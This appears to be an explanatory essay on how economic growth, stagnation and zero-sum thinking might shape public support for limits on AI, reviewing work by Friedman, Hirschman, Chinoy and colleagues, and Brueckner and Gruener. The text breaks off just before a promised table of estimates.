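# Economic growth expectations and public tolerance for limits on AI

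## Why growth might decide whether people accept limits on AI

Economic growth is the yearly rise in a country's output per person, after inflation. Most economists value it because it makes people richer. Some argue that it also makes people more tolerant and more attached to democracy, and that when growth stops, people start to treat their neighbours' gains as their own losses. Many people hope artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up growth, and many want governments to slow AI down because it might take jobs, concentrate power or cause a catastrophe. Rules that slow AI could also slow growth, and if these economists are right, slower growth could weaken the public consent that the rules need. But the same psychology could also increase support for limits, because people who have seen few gains for years and expect AI's gains to go to others might be the first to demand them.

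### Growth, expectations and zero-sum thinking

Growth is the rate at which income rises, not the level of income, so a rich country can stagnate while a poor one grows fast. Small differences in the rate become large over time. Income doubles in about 70 years at 1% a year, 35 years at 2% and 23 years at 3%. Suppose a child is born thirty years after a parent and ends up at the same place in the income ranking. The child earns about 35% more than the parent did at the same age if growth is 1%, 81% more if it is 2% and 143% more if it is 3%.

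Growth expectations are what people believe will happen to their own and their country's living standards. These expectations are low in much of the world. Pew Research Center's *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* (January 2025) reports that a median of 57% across the surveyed countries said children would grow up financially worse off than their parents, while 34% said better off. About three-quarters of people in the United States and Canada said worse off. *Americans Expect Children To Be Worse Off Financially Than Their Parents* (Draeger, 2025) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 51% of Americans said children would be worse off, 18% said about the same and 14% said better off.

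*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) defines zero-sum thinking as the belief that gains for one person or group tend to mean losses for others. This is roughly true in an economy without growth, because if average income stays the same, one person's income can rise only if someone else's falls. In a growing economy the belief is usually false, though people may still hold it.

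### Populism, liberal norms and limits on AI

In *Populism*, the political scientists Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser define populism as a "thin-centered ideology" that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. It is "thin-centered" because it has few policies of its own and is combined with a fuller ideology, such as nationalism or socialism. Because the division is moral, populists can win office and still campaign against the elite. Populism is compatible with elections, but according to the University of Oslo's guide to the term, it conflicts with the liberal side of modern democracy: minority rights, checks and balances, and the rule of law.

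Liberal norms are tolerance of minorities, support for equal rights, and acceptance of democratic rules and their results. These are attitudes, but institutions can also be more or less liberal. Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026) presents scores from the V-Dem project, which rates countries from 0 to 1 on free elections, individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and constraints on the executive. A populist campaign against AI companies can succeed without damaging these attitudes or institutions, for example if voters lawfully ban a data centre and remain as tolerant as before.

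Limits on AI are public rules that slow, set conditions on, or forbid building or using it. Mild limits require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report what they find. A pause goes further by temporarily halting the development of systems above some level of capability. Proposals often use the computing power that goes into training as a proxy for capability, and exempt smaller systems. A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on an activity, which in AI politics is usually building data centres. A ban has no end date. These measures would reduce growth by very different amounts. A month of testing delays one product, a worldwide pause could hold back a whole technology, and a county's moratorium may only move a data centre to the next county.

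### Friedman's two comparisons

The best-known case that growth supports liberal norms comes from Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard. *The Moral Case for Growth* (Friedman, 2005) defines growth unusually, as "a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens". A country's output can therefore rise strongly without any growth in his sense. *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, his essay from about 2010, gives an example. Between 2000 and 2007 the American economy expanded solidly, but median family income rose only from $63,400 to $63,700 in constant dollars, because most of the gains went to people already at the top.

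Friedman begins by arguing that people usually judge how well they are doing by comparison, rather than by an absolute standard. They ask whether they live better than they or their families used to, and whether they live better than their friends, neighbours and colleagues. He thinks this explains why richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet the country as a whole does not become happier as it gets richer. People adjust to whatever they have, and Friedman concedes this point to growth's critics.

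Everybody can live better than they did ten years ago, but one family can move up relative to others only if another moves down. When incomes are rising, most people are doing well compared with their own past, so they care less about their rank and lose little they care about when somebody else gets ahead. In Friedman's account, the self-protective instinct behind discrimination, hostility to immigrants and meanness towards the poor "takes a back seat" when people feel that they are getting ahead. When incomes stall, people can no longer take comfort in comparing themselves with their own past, so they go back to comparing themselves with others.

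On this view, tolerance depends more on whether people feel they are getting ahead than on how high their incomes are. A poor country can become more liberal long before it reaches Western incomes if it is growing and shares the proceeds, and a rich country can turn intolerant once enough of its citizens lose the sense of getting ahead. Because people get used to any standard of living, the effect of a single windfall should wear off, so incomes have to keep rising to sustain tolerance.

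Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. In the United States, he finds widening rights and more generous treatment of the poor in three periods of growth: the decade and a half after the Civil War, the years just before the First World War and the quarter-century after the Second. He contrasts these with periods of stagnation: the 1880s and 1890s, with their Jim Crow laws and agitation against immigrants, Catholics and Jews; the 1920s, with a revived Ku Klux Klan and new immigration quotas; and the 1980s and early 1990s, with their militias and anti-immigrant feeling. Matching eras to moods leaves a lot of room for judgement. The 1920s are an odd example of stagnation, since most historians describe the years after 1921 as a boom. Germany fits his argument better, since the Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, before the Depression hit Germany harder than any other European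 country.

In his *Review of Ben Friedman's "The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth"*, republished by Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong picks out a more systematic comparison from the book. In the average country in the late twentieth century, income per person fell by 1.4% in a year with a military coup, rose by 1.4% in a year when power changed hands constitutionally, and rose by 2.7% in a year with no major transfer of power. The pattern fits Friedman's thesis, but coups can damage economies as well as result from bad ones, and Friedman thinks that growth and democracy reinforce each other. Later researchers tested the thesis properly against people's values and votes.

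Friedman wrote in 2005 that if China kept growing, its citizens would eventually enjoy more political democracy. China grew for most of the next two decades and remains a one-party state. His forecast could still come true, since he said "eventually," but it looks weaker each year.

The part of the theory most relevant to AI may be its argument about policy. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, Friedman (2006) observes that markets put no price on tolerance or democracy. If growth produces more of both, private decisions will deliver too little growth, and governments should aim for more than the market would provide. He adds that this holds only if growth's unpriced benefits outweigh its unpriced harms. By this reasoning, a rule that slows AI has a downside that no company's accounts would show. But people who want to limit AI think the unpriced harms are very large, up to and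 including human extinction, so in their view AI-driven growth fails Friedman's condition.

### The New Deal exception

Friedman concedes that the United States of the 1930s does not fit the theory. Incomes collapsed, yet the country became more open and democratic. Under the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief, public works and reform, the government tried to spread opportunity to groups that had missed out on earlier prosperity. Friedman tentatively suggests that so many people shared the distress that a sense of being "in the same sinking ship" overcame the usual rivalry.

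DeLong offers a more specific version, which he calls a guess. Before the Depression, the mostly Protestant middle classes of the farms, towns and cities did not believe they shared interests with non-white rural workers or with Catholic and Jewish immigrants. The Depression impoverished enough of them to change their minds. He also thinks it could have gone otherwise, and points to Huey Long in Louisiana and Father Coughlin, the radio priest. He thinks Friedman does not really know why America escaped. In his defence, Friedman cites the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who held that a single exception cannot falsify a historical hypothesis.

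This explanation is fair as far as it goes, but it weakens the theory more than the exception itself does. If shared losses can bring people together, then intolerance depends not only on whether incomes are rising but also on whether people think somebody else is escaping the damage. The same worldwide slump strengthened democracy in America and destroyed it in Germany, and a theory that allows for both outcomes needs a way to predict which will occur. The American case was also mixed. Friedman records that antisemitism grew during the decade, and that even after the Kristallnacht pogrom of November 1938, both the public and Congress opposed admitting 20,000 German Jewish refugee children.

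If the sinking-ship explanation is right, a limit on AI that slowed everyone's economic gains equally might do less political harm than one that slowed wage growth while the owners of AI companies kept getting richer.

### Hirschman's tunnel

Friedman's mechanism requires people's own incomes to rise. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) presents an older idea that does not require this. Albert Hirschman, a development economist, wrote the main text, and Michael Rothschild added a mathematical appendix.

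Hirschman imagines being stuck in a traffic jam in the left lane of a tunnel, with both lanes going the same way. When the cars in the right lane start to move, he cheers up even though he is still stuck, because he takes it as a sign that his lane will move next. Hirschman calls this early good mood the tunnel effect. If only the right lane keeps moving, he and the other drivers on the left begin to suspect foul play, and some eventually cross the double line. Tolerance of inequality, he writes, is "like a credit that falls due at a certain date".

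He found signs of it in surveys by researchers who had often been looking for anger. In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of the residents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Most of them still agreed that the growth of industry had benefited people like themselves. They were thinking of friends and acquaintances who had found jobs.

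Rothschild's appendix distinguishes two reasons why A's welfare changes when B gets richer. A may feel envy or goodwill towards B, and A also treats B's success as news about A's own future income. The tunnel effect occurs when this news is good, and it can be strong enough to outweigh A's envy.

The appendix also shows how patience runs out. Let B's income grow at a steady rate g while A's stays flat, and let A's hope of sharing in the gains fade at a steady rate h. If A feels neither envy nor goodwill, A's welfare after t years is

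W(t) = W(0) + k · g · t · e^(−ht)

where k stands for how much that hope counted at the start. Welfare climbs at first because B's success keeps growing. It peaks at t = 1/h and then sinks back to where it began. If hope halves every five years, the peak comes after about seven. Faster growth for B makes the peak higher but does not postpone it. And if A is at all envious, A's welfare eventually drops below its starting point and keeps falling. No recession or scandal has to set off the turn, so a government may get no warning.

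Hirschman thought the tunnel effect would be weak or absent where the people left behind could not imagine making the same gains themselves. This might be because the gains went to one ethnic group, one region or foreigners, or because people put success down to favouritism rather than luck. He also expected tolerance to fall as a few large firms came to dominate an economy. He was writing about developing countries half a century ago, but AI looks unlikely to produce the tunnel effect on any of these conditions. A small number of very large companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the leading systems. A translator in Lyon has little reason to think she will be the next to benefit. People who already expect their children to be poorer than themselves are also unlikely to be waiting patiently for their turn.

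Hirschman also describes the opposite reaction. The anthropologist George Foster had written about peasant communities that believed the supply of all good things was fixed. In such a community, when B gets ahead, A expects to lose something soon. A's apparent envy may really be worry about becoming poorer, not just about ranking lower. Hirschman thought that in a society with no experience of sustained growth, the choice between hope and fear could rest "on a knife's edge" and would depend on how people explained the first gains they saw. If so, a lot depends on distributional framing, which means presenting a policy or technology in terms of who gains and who loses.

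### Frey's warning about AI

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, has applied this way of thinking to AI. In a World Economic Forum interview at Davos (2026), he said that economies without growth "eventually become a zero-sum game". People come to assume that another person's gain must be their loss, and politics becomes polarised. He thinks this is already happening. In *Why progress stops*, he told Pethokoukis that productivity has been stagnating in Europe, Britain, the United States and probably China. He expects the polarisation to get worse if AI does not lift growth.

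He also sees a risk to public budgets. Investment in AI infrastructure pushes up interest rates while governments already owe a great deal, so an AI boom that brought no growth could squeeze public services. This is an example of growth dependence, in which pensions, public debt, jobs and political bargains rely on continued growth.

Frey accepts that AI carries real risks and needs some regulation, but he worries that compliance would favor large firms, which can make up the cost by gaining market share, while small firms cannot. He thinks regulating AI as heavily as medicines would leave a handful of companies with enormous economic and political power. Nor does he think growth solves every problem. If companies use AI only to automate existing work, he expects productivity to rise but not employment, and many professionals to lose status as well as pay. He doubted that AI would bring much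 growth partly because of weaknesses in older systems, such as Go programs that amateurs could beat in 2023. Those doubts are now dated, but his conditional claim about politics does not depend on them.

### Three claims about stagnation and AI

The first claim is that stagnant societies want the growth AI could bring and reject limits on it, because people who have gone years without a real rise in income will resent a rule that seems to deny them one. If this is right, support for limits should fall in recessions and in places where growth has been slow, and voters should side with politicians who loosen AI rules in the name of prosperity. The claim assumes people believe some of the growth would reach them, a belief Hirschman thought would run out.

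The second claim is that people in stagnant societies see AI's gains as their own losses and demand limits. If so, pessimists and zero-sum thinkers should support restrictions most strongly, and news that AI is enriching its owners should add to their number. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see this danger, and both have published proposals for sharing the gains, including shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a new tax system. These are forms of compensation, which means helping people who lose from a change, through transfers, retraining or guaranteed jobs, instead of preventing the change. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay that draws on polls and historical parallels, argues that such offers cannot prevent American populism. It considers a future in which output soars and work disappears, which would be a hard test of Friedman's theory. If transfers raised most people's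 living standards, that future would count as growth under his definition, but people might still be furious.

The third claim is that limits on AI cause stagnation and so weaken liberal norms, whatever the public thinks of the limits. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the economic argument. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then drive nearly all improvement in living standards, and pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. The political argument, that stagnation weakens liberal norms, comes from Friedman's theory.

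Growth would decide whether people accept limits on AI only if four conditions hold. AI has to become the main source of growth, and the limit has to hold back the part of AI that produces it. One commenter on the post thought a limit would not do this, because even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, growth would still climb above 5% a year as companies adapted existing systems to robots and other uses. At that rate income doubles in about 14 years. The post's author was very sceptical, and replied that most pause proposals would restrict the supply of chips, which would slow robotics as well. The third condition is that the majority would have received the lost growth, and the fourth is that people feel the loss of something they never had. The fourth is a problem for the claim, because in Friedman's account people compare their lives with their own past, not with a future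 that a rule prevented. A country that kept growing at 2% under a pause might give up enormous gains without anyone's living standards stalling.

The first two claims lead to opposite predictions, but each could be true of different people. Those who expect a share of the gains might oppose limits, while those who expect none might demand them. The third claim could be true whichever side wins. For example, voters could ask for a limit on AI, get it, and then become less tolerant when the economy stagnated.

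## Growing up in a slow economy and seeing the world as zero-sum

People in stagnant societies will demand limits on AI out of fear for their own share only if slow growth makes them think in zero-sum terms. Friedman and Hirschman used history and scattered surveys to argue that it does something like this. The best measurements come from the American survey by Chinoy and colleagues, who took their hypothesis from George Foster, an anthropologist Hirschman had also drawn on.

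Foster studied villagers in rural Mexico in the 1960s and called their belief in a fixed supply of good things the "image of limited good". Chinoy and colleagues suggest that parents pass this belief on to their children, who may keep it long after the economy has started to grow. The researchers also expect the belief to spread again when growth stops.

### Four questions and one index

Between October 2020 and July 2023, the researchers surveyed about 20,400 US residents online. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. One was that if people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens. The others made the same kind of claim about ethnic groups, income classes and countries that trade with each other.

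People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. The researchers combined the answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between respondents. The four weights were similar, between 0.40 and 0.55, so the index is nearly a plain average. It captures a little over half of the variation in the answers. The index runs from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1 (most zero-sum), with a mean of 0.514 and a standard deviation of 0.211.

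Using four questions keeps the index from simply measuring party politics. Democrats gave more zero-sum answers about ethnic groups, trade and income classes, while Republicans gave more zero-sum answers about non-citizens. Across all four questions, Democrats scored slightly higher on average, but scores varied far more within each party than between the two.

### Families that moved up

Respondents rated their household's income relative to other American families on a five-point scale, from "far below average" to "far above average". They did the same for the household they grew up in and for the households in which their father and grandfather grew up. The difference in points between two generations measures mobility.

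Each step respondents had risen above their parents' position was associated with a score about 0.022 lower on the zero-sum index, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The associations for earlier generations were similar, at 0.024 for the parents' rise and 0.019 for the grandparents'. A respondent whose family rose one step in each of the three generations would therefore score about 0.065 lower. Among people with the same income today, each step up from the parents' position was associated with a score 0.044 lower. People may misremember their family's income, and zero-sum thinking may affect how they remember the past, so the researchers also measured mobility by occupation and found the same pattern.

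Upward moves account for almost all of this. People whose families had moved down were not significantly more zero-sum in their thinking than people whose families had stayed in place, which does not fit well with the idea that decline causes resentment.

The mobility result is also weaker evidence about growth than it appears, because it measures rank. One family can rise in rank only if another falls, and an economy could triple in size without any family changing rank. Friedman thought growth worked by letting everyone do better than they had in the past, which a measure of rank cannot test.

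### Growth in the first twenty years of life

For a test of growth itself, Chinoy and colleagues turned to the World Values Survey, a long-running series of surveys around the world. It includes one zero-sum question, which about 192,000 people in 72 countries have answered. Respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most zero-sum. For each person they then calculated the average yearly growth of output per person in that person's country over the first 20 years of life. They estimated an equation of this form:

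zero-sum answer = country-and-wave effect + birth-year effect + β × childhood growth + controls + error

The country-and-wave effect absorbs everything that people in one country share at the time of one survey, such as the national culture, the government and the state of the economy. The birth-year effect absorbs whatever people born in the same year share across the world. The controls are age, age squared and gender.

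The remaining comparison is between generation gaps in different countries. Suppose economic growth slowed between the childhoods of older and younger people in one country, but sped up in another. If growth during childhood affects whether people see the world as zero-sum, young people should hold that view more strongly, relative to their elders, in the first country than in the second.

People who grew up with faster economic growth were less zero-sum in their thinking. Among 91,029 respondents, the estimate of β was −0.372 with a standard error of 0.099, which is much further from zero than chance would normally produce.

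The effect is very small, though. If one cohort grew up with 1% annual growth and an otherwise similar one with 3%, average income would rise over 20 years by 22% for the first and 81% for the second. The predicted difference in their zero-sum answers is 0.372 × 0.02, or about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.004 to 0.011. On the original ten-point scale this is about 0.07 points, equivalent to one person in fifteen moving by one point. Even if the economy shrank by 5% a year during one cohort's childhood and grew by 5% a year during the other's, the predicted difference would be less than 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale.

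If this estimate is roughly right, a limit on AI that took a percentage point or two off growth for a generation would barely change how much that generation saw the world as zero-sum. A limit that reduced growth far more might have a larger effect, but a reduction that large would be outside the range of experience the estimate is based on.

### Can one question carry the result?

The growth test relies on a single question about getting rich. When Chinoy and colleagues asked 8,801 of their American respondents this question, the answers correlated only 0.18 with their four-question index, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in the index. The researchers consider it a reasonable measure because the correlation is positive and statistically significant, but with that many respondents even a weak correlation would be significant.

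The question may partly measure what people think of the rich. Across the World Values Survey, people who gave zero-sum answers placed themselves further to the left. A childhood of fast growth might make people think better of wealth without changing how they see immigrants, minorities or foreign countries. Davidai and Tepper (2023) point out in their review, *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, that most researchers have treated zero-sum thinking as a general trait, but whether people express it also depends on their motives and the situation.

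A better measure could show a larger effect or none. It is hard to know which until somebody asks several zero-sum questions in many countries.

### Age or generation

In the American data, younger people think in more zero-sum terms than older people. Chinoy and colleagues compared each cohort's zero-sum thinking with income growth among the poorer half of the population during the cohort's first 20 years. Growth was strong for those born in the 1940s and weak for those born after 1970, and zero-sum thinking rose as growth fell. According to the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), the researchers attribute the age gap to childhood growth rather than to age itself.

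Data from a single country cannot settle this, because in any one survey the people who grew up in the boom years are also the oldest. The researchers acknowledge the problem, so they used the international data. Vazquez-Olivieri, Kricheli-Katz and Keysar put more weight on ageing in *Zero-sum beliefs across age and generations* (2025). Vazquez-Olivieri told UChicago News, in *Listen to grandma—life's not a zero-sum game*, that people who see the world as zero-sum now "should become less zero-sum" as they get older.

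Ageing and slow growth could both play a part. In the international test, the link between growth and zero-sum thinking remains after allowing for an ageing effect that is the same everywhere. But the link is too weak to explain much of the American age gap, which is several hundredths of a point on the index. A slowdown of two percentage points would predict a gap of less than one hundredth, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. If ageing explains most of the rest, today's young Americans will become less zero-sum as they get older, and their current attitudes are a poor guide to what voters will think of AI in 2050.

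### Does slow growth cause it?

A child's beliefs cannot slow a national economy, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but other explanations remain. Countries that grew quickly usually also built schools, and some opened to trade or changed their system of government during the same years. The country-and-wave effects do not remove such changes, because the changes affected some generations in a country and not others. The controls do not include education. Also, everyone born in the same country in the same year has the same growth figure, so the data contain far fewer separate childhood economies than respondents.

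Other parts of the American survey suggest that growth is at most one of several sources of zero-sum thinking. With other characteristics held constant, immigrants scored 0.044 lower on the index than people whose families had been in the country for generations. Black Americans scored about 0.048 higher than white Americans, and those who reported enslaved ancestors scored higher than other Black respondents. Slavery did enrich some people at the expense of others. Chinoy told the American Economic Association that "there are reasons that people adopt this worldview", and he would like people to dismiss it as irrational less often.

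People's sense of decline may also matter more than their actual incomes. Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents*, surveyed 353 Americans twice, ten months apart. Those who felt that their status had slipped over the past year had become slightly more zero-sum, while changes in income or education made no difference. Zero-sum thinking may in turn affect income, since people who were more zero-sum at the start had somewhat lower incomes ten months later, even after controlling for their earlier income. Both effects were small, and fewer than half of the participants came back for the second survey. If feelings of decline do make people more zero-sum, growth figures could be a poor guide to how zero-sum a population will become. A government that slowed AI might do more harm by convincing people they had been left behind than by lowering their incomes.

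Zero-sum politics may arise even without slow growth. In *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025) use a mathematical model of elections to show how this can happen when a policy will help some voters and hurt others, and voters have different information. A voter who is unsure who will gain sees others support the policy and reasons that they probably know it is good for them, which makes it more likely that she will lose. When enough voters reason this way, a majority can reject a policy it would otherwise have favoured. AI seems to fit this model well, because few people know whether they will gain from it and its strongest promoters often own shares in AI companies. On this account, clear and believable information about who gains would reassure people more than faster growth would.

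### What zero-sum thinkers want from government

Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinkers want more redistribution from rich to poor, are more likely to support affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and want tighter limits on immigration. These links remained after they controlled for party, income, education and other beliefs, such as whether success comes from luck or effort.

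Supporting both taxes on the rich and limits on immigration makes sense if people want to correct a harm. Someone who thinks the rich got their money at the expense of the poor has a reason to tax them, and someone who thinks immigrants gain at the expense of citizens has a reason to keep them out. Stefanie Stantcheva, one of the researchers, gave this explanation in *Why are we so divided?* (DeSmith, 2024), saying that people who think some groups get ahead at others' expense want the government to step in.

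The link between zero-sum thinking and support for redistribution was stronger in households with incomes over $100,000 than in those under $25,000, although the richer households would pay for the redistribution. The link with support for gender equality was stronger among men than among women. Self-interest alone would predict a different pattern in both cases.

The immigration result was the weakest of the four, and much of it comes from an overlap between the questions. Among people without recent immigrant ancestors, going from 0 to 1 on the zero-sum index raised hostility to immigration by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.07 when the researchers left the statement about non-citizens out of the index. The most zero-sum Democrats were more opposed to immigration than other Democrats, and they voted for Donald Trump in 2016 at an unusually high rate.

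A zero-sum voter may be more worried than her neighbours about discrimination against Black Americans and also more worried about immigrants, so zero-sum thinking is not the same as hostility to liberal norms. Evidence that slow growth makes people think in more zero-sum terms would not by itself show that it makes them less tolerant.

### Zero-sum thinking and democratic rules

Andrews Fearon and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, about their commitment to democratic rules. Participants rated statements such as "I would defend the right of my political opponents to vote", and said whether violence is sometimes necessary to achieve political goals. People who saw the world as more zero-sum were less committed to equal voting rights and more willing to bend the democratic process for their side and to accept violence. This held after the researchers controlled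 for politics, age, sex, income and education.

In a further survey of 455 people, participants who scored one standard deviation higher in zero-sum thinking scored about a third of a standard deviation lower in commitment to voting rights. A belief that winning matters more than democracy accounted for part of this link. In another survey, of 504 people, the more zero-sum participants trusted nearly everyone less, including courts, police, journalists, scientists and their own friends and relatives. The difference was smallest for trust in government, perhaps because hardly anyone trusted it much.

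These are correlations in fairly small samples of paid online survey takers. *The zero-sum mindset* (Andrews Fearon and Götz, 2024), a later and larger set of studies by two of the researchers, again links zero-sum thinking to a lack of cooperation. It covers more than 10,000 people in six countries, according to UBC Psychology's *New research*.

A bigger obstacle to using this work to support Friedman is that Andrews Fearon and colleagues deliberately left economic questions out of their measure. In a sample of 821 people, they found that beliefs about economic gains and losses formed a separate group from the general belief that life is a zero-sum game. People also agreed with the economic statements much more. They therefore linked weak support for democracy to the general belief, while Chinoy and colleagues linked economic growth during childhood to a purely economic question. Nobody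 has traced the whole chain from slow growth to economic zero-sum beliefs, then to a general zero-sum outlook, and then to weaker support for democracy.

A small study of the 2024 US presidential election gives another reason to doubt that growing up in a slow economy shapes people's politics by making them see the world as zero-sum. In *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*, Khan, Hei and colleagues asked about 120 Americans to rate eleven zero-sum statements. Two were economic, including "The wealth of a few is acquired at the expense of many". Eight were about social identity, such as "Less discrimination against minorities means more discrimination against whites". Participants agreed far more with the economic statements, and Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed with them to a similar degree. Answers to the identity statements predicted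 whether participants had voted for Trump or Kamala Harris, even after the researchers controlled for political ideology, but answers to the economic statements did not. The two sets of beliefs were almost uncorrelated.

This seems to contradict Chinoy and colleagues, who found a single outlook behind all four of their questions. The difference may come from the wording. Chinoy and colleagues' statement about ethnic groups does not specify which group gains or loses, so people on either side can agree with it. In the identity statements quoted by Khan and colleagues, men or white people lose. Their study had only about 100 Trump and Harris voters and two economic questions, so it could easily have missed a modest economic effect. But it does suggest that voters react less to the general idea of winners and losers than to specific claims about which groups win and lose.

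### A direct test of Friedman's thesis

The economists Davis and Knauss (2013) tested Friedman's argument without looking at zero-sum beliefs. They also used the World Values Survey, but chose a question about whether people should provide for themselves or the government should make sure everyone is provided for. They averaged the answers by country and year, which gave them 154 observations from 84 countries between 1989 and 2007, and compared these averages with economic growth.

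The rate of growth had no significant effect on support for government responsibility, whether Davis and Knauss measured it over one year, five years or ten. But when growth rose above its five-year average by one standard deviation, support was about 0.20 standard deviations higher. They call this a modified version of Friedman's hypothesis.

If people respond only when growth speeds up, as the modification holds, then a permanently higher growth rate would make them more generous only temporarily, and only ever-faster growth could sustain the effect. A sudden slowdown after a boom could then sour public attitudes for a while, but a country growing steadily under a limit on AI would suffer no lasting harm.

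Even the modified result is fragile. It was not statistically significant in the richer half of the sample, where most of Friedman's examples belong. It also disappeared when the researchers compared each country only with itself, but that test had little power because they had fewer than two observations per country on average. They do not claim to have found a causal effect.

The question also probably does not measure what Friedman cared about, since people can want the government to provide for everyone without being tolerant or attached to democracy. Davis and Knauss treat support for government provision as a sign of the generosity that comes with growth. But Chinoy and colleagues used the same survey question and found more support among zero-sum thinkers, whose outlook they associate with stagnation. Some people probably support the welfare state because they feel secure, and others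 because they think the rich have robbed them. The question does not separate these groups, so it cannot test Friedman's theory well.

### Zero-sum beliefs and AI

No published study appears to measure zero-sum beliefs and attitudes to limits on AI in the same people. The nearest work concerns jobs. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports a survey of over 1,500 American workers in which 24% called AI a direct threat to their own career and 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. Someone can hold either view without believing that anybody else gains from the loss. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research which found that people who see AI as a replacement for human workers think worse of democracy. The researchers did not examine the psychology behind this, so zero-sum thinking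 is only one possible explanation.

Zero-sum thinkers could favour or oppose limits on AI, depending on whom they see as the rival. They favour both taxing the rich and keeping out newcomers who might compete for jobs, which suggests they would favour limits on AI too. A person who thinks AI companies are getting rich at workers' expense has a reason to want a pause. But one of the four statements in the American index is about trade between countries, and a person who agrees with it may think that China will take whatever America gives up. She could be just as zero-sum as the first person and oppose the pause for that reason.

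## Slow growth and votes for extreme parties in Europe

If slow growth weakens liberal norms, through zero-sum thinking or in some other way, parties that reject those norms should win more votes when growth slows. Europe has had such parties for decades, and in *Growth and Extremism*, Brueckner and Gruener (2016) measured how much growth affects support for them. They also offered a reason why the growth rate should affect votes when the level of income does not.

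### A gamble on staying among the favoured

Voters in the model choose between a moderate and an extreme government, which then stays in power for two periods, the present and the future. Under the moderate government, people keep what they earn, and everyone's income grows at the same rate. The extreme government takes all the income of a minority and shares it equally among everyone else. Voters know whether they belong to that minority today, but the government may target different people later, so nobody who benefits now can be sure of benefiting in the future.

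Leaving ordinary taxes aside, a voter who is safe today supports the extreme party if

(y + b)^α − y^α > δ · g^α · [y^α − (1 − p)(y + b)^α]

where y is her income today, b is her share of the confiscated money, p is the chance that she becomes a victim later, and g is the factor by which incomes grow between the two periods. The weight she gives to the future is δ, and α, a number between 0 and 1, makes her averse to risk. The left side is her gain today and the right side is her expected loss later.

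Growth affects only what the voter stands to lose from the gamble. Faster growth gives more weight to the future, when she might lose everything. When growth is slow, she has less to lose, so the gamble looks better.

For example, suppose the government takes all the income of a tenth of the population, choosing the victims afresh each time. Suppose also that the periods are 20 years apart, voters weigh them equally and α is one half. If incomes grow by 1% a year, everyone who is safe today and earns less than 98% of the average income backs the extreme party. If they grow by 3% a year, that threshold falls to 89%.

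The level of income doesn't affect the result because b is a fixed fraction of average income. If everyone's income doubles, both sides of the inequality rise in the same proportion and nobody changes her mind. A rich country that stops growing is therefore as exposed as a poor one. Friedman reached the same conclusion by assuming that people compare their lives with their own past, an assumption this model doesn't need.

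The model also implies that growth should not affect the far left. Communists take from the rich and give to the poor, so a poor voter knows she will gain in both periods, whatever the growth rate. Far-right movements, by contrast, can change their minds about who belongs. Brueckner and Gruener cite Ernst Röhm, who led the Nazi stormtroopers until Hitler turned on him in 1934.

This explanation works only if people worry that a far-right government might target them. Many far-right voters probably think that only other people are at risk, so growth should not affect their votes. Brueckner and Gruener mention two simpler explanations: voters may punish whoever governed during a slump, or they may care about improvement in their lives, as Friedman thought. Neither explains why disappointed voters would choose an extreme party over the moderate opposition.

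### Sixteen countries over three decades

Brueckner and Gruener tested the model with the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. Twice a year, interviewers asked about 1,100 people in each country how they would vote in a general election the next day. The data cover 16 countries between 1970 and 2002, though some entered the survey late. On average, 1.6% of respondents chose an extreme-right party and 4.1% an extreme-left one. The extreme right includes France's National Front and Austria's Freedom Party, but also milder parties such as Norway's Progress Party. Five countries, including Britain, Spain and Sweden, had no party that the researchers counted as extreme right, which pulls the average effect towards zero.

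The study found that the extreme right gained more support in countries where growth had slowed more than elsewhere. Each percentage point of growth lost over the previous half-year was associated with 0.14 points more support, while the level of income made no difference. The study found no systematic effect for the extreme left, but this contrast is uncertain because the left-wing estimate of 0.07 is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 0.14.

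Causation could also run the other way, for example if the rise of an extreme party scared off investors. The researchers therefore used the world oil price as an instrument, something that changes growth but should not affect votes in any other way. When oil prices rise, growth slows most in countries that import a lot of oil, and European voters don't set the world price. Using only the changes in growth caused by oil prices, the researchers estimated that each point of lost growth raised support for extreme parties by 0.37 points.

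The model predicts a weaker effect in unequal countries, where fewer people have incomes near the point at which voters switch sides. The oil-price estimate was 0.89 in the eight more equal countries and close to zero in the eight less equal ones, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

The same economists, using the German spelling of their names, Brückner and Grüner, had earlier reported a larger effect. In a column about a 2010 draft, which the 2016 paper replaced, they estimated the effect at roughly one point, and up to two points in more equal countries.

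Suppose growth falls from 2% to 0.5%, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. The estimates imply the following gains for the extreme right.

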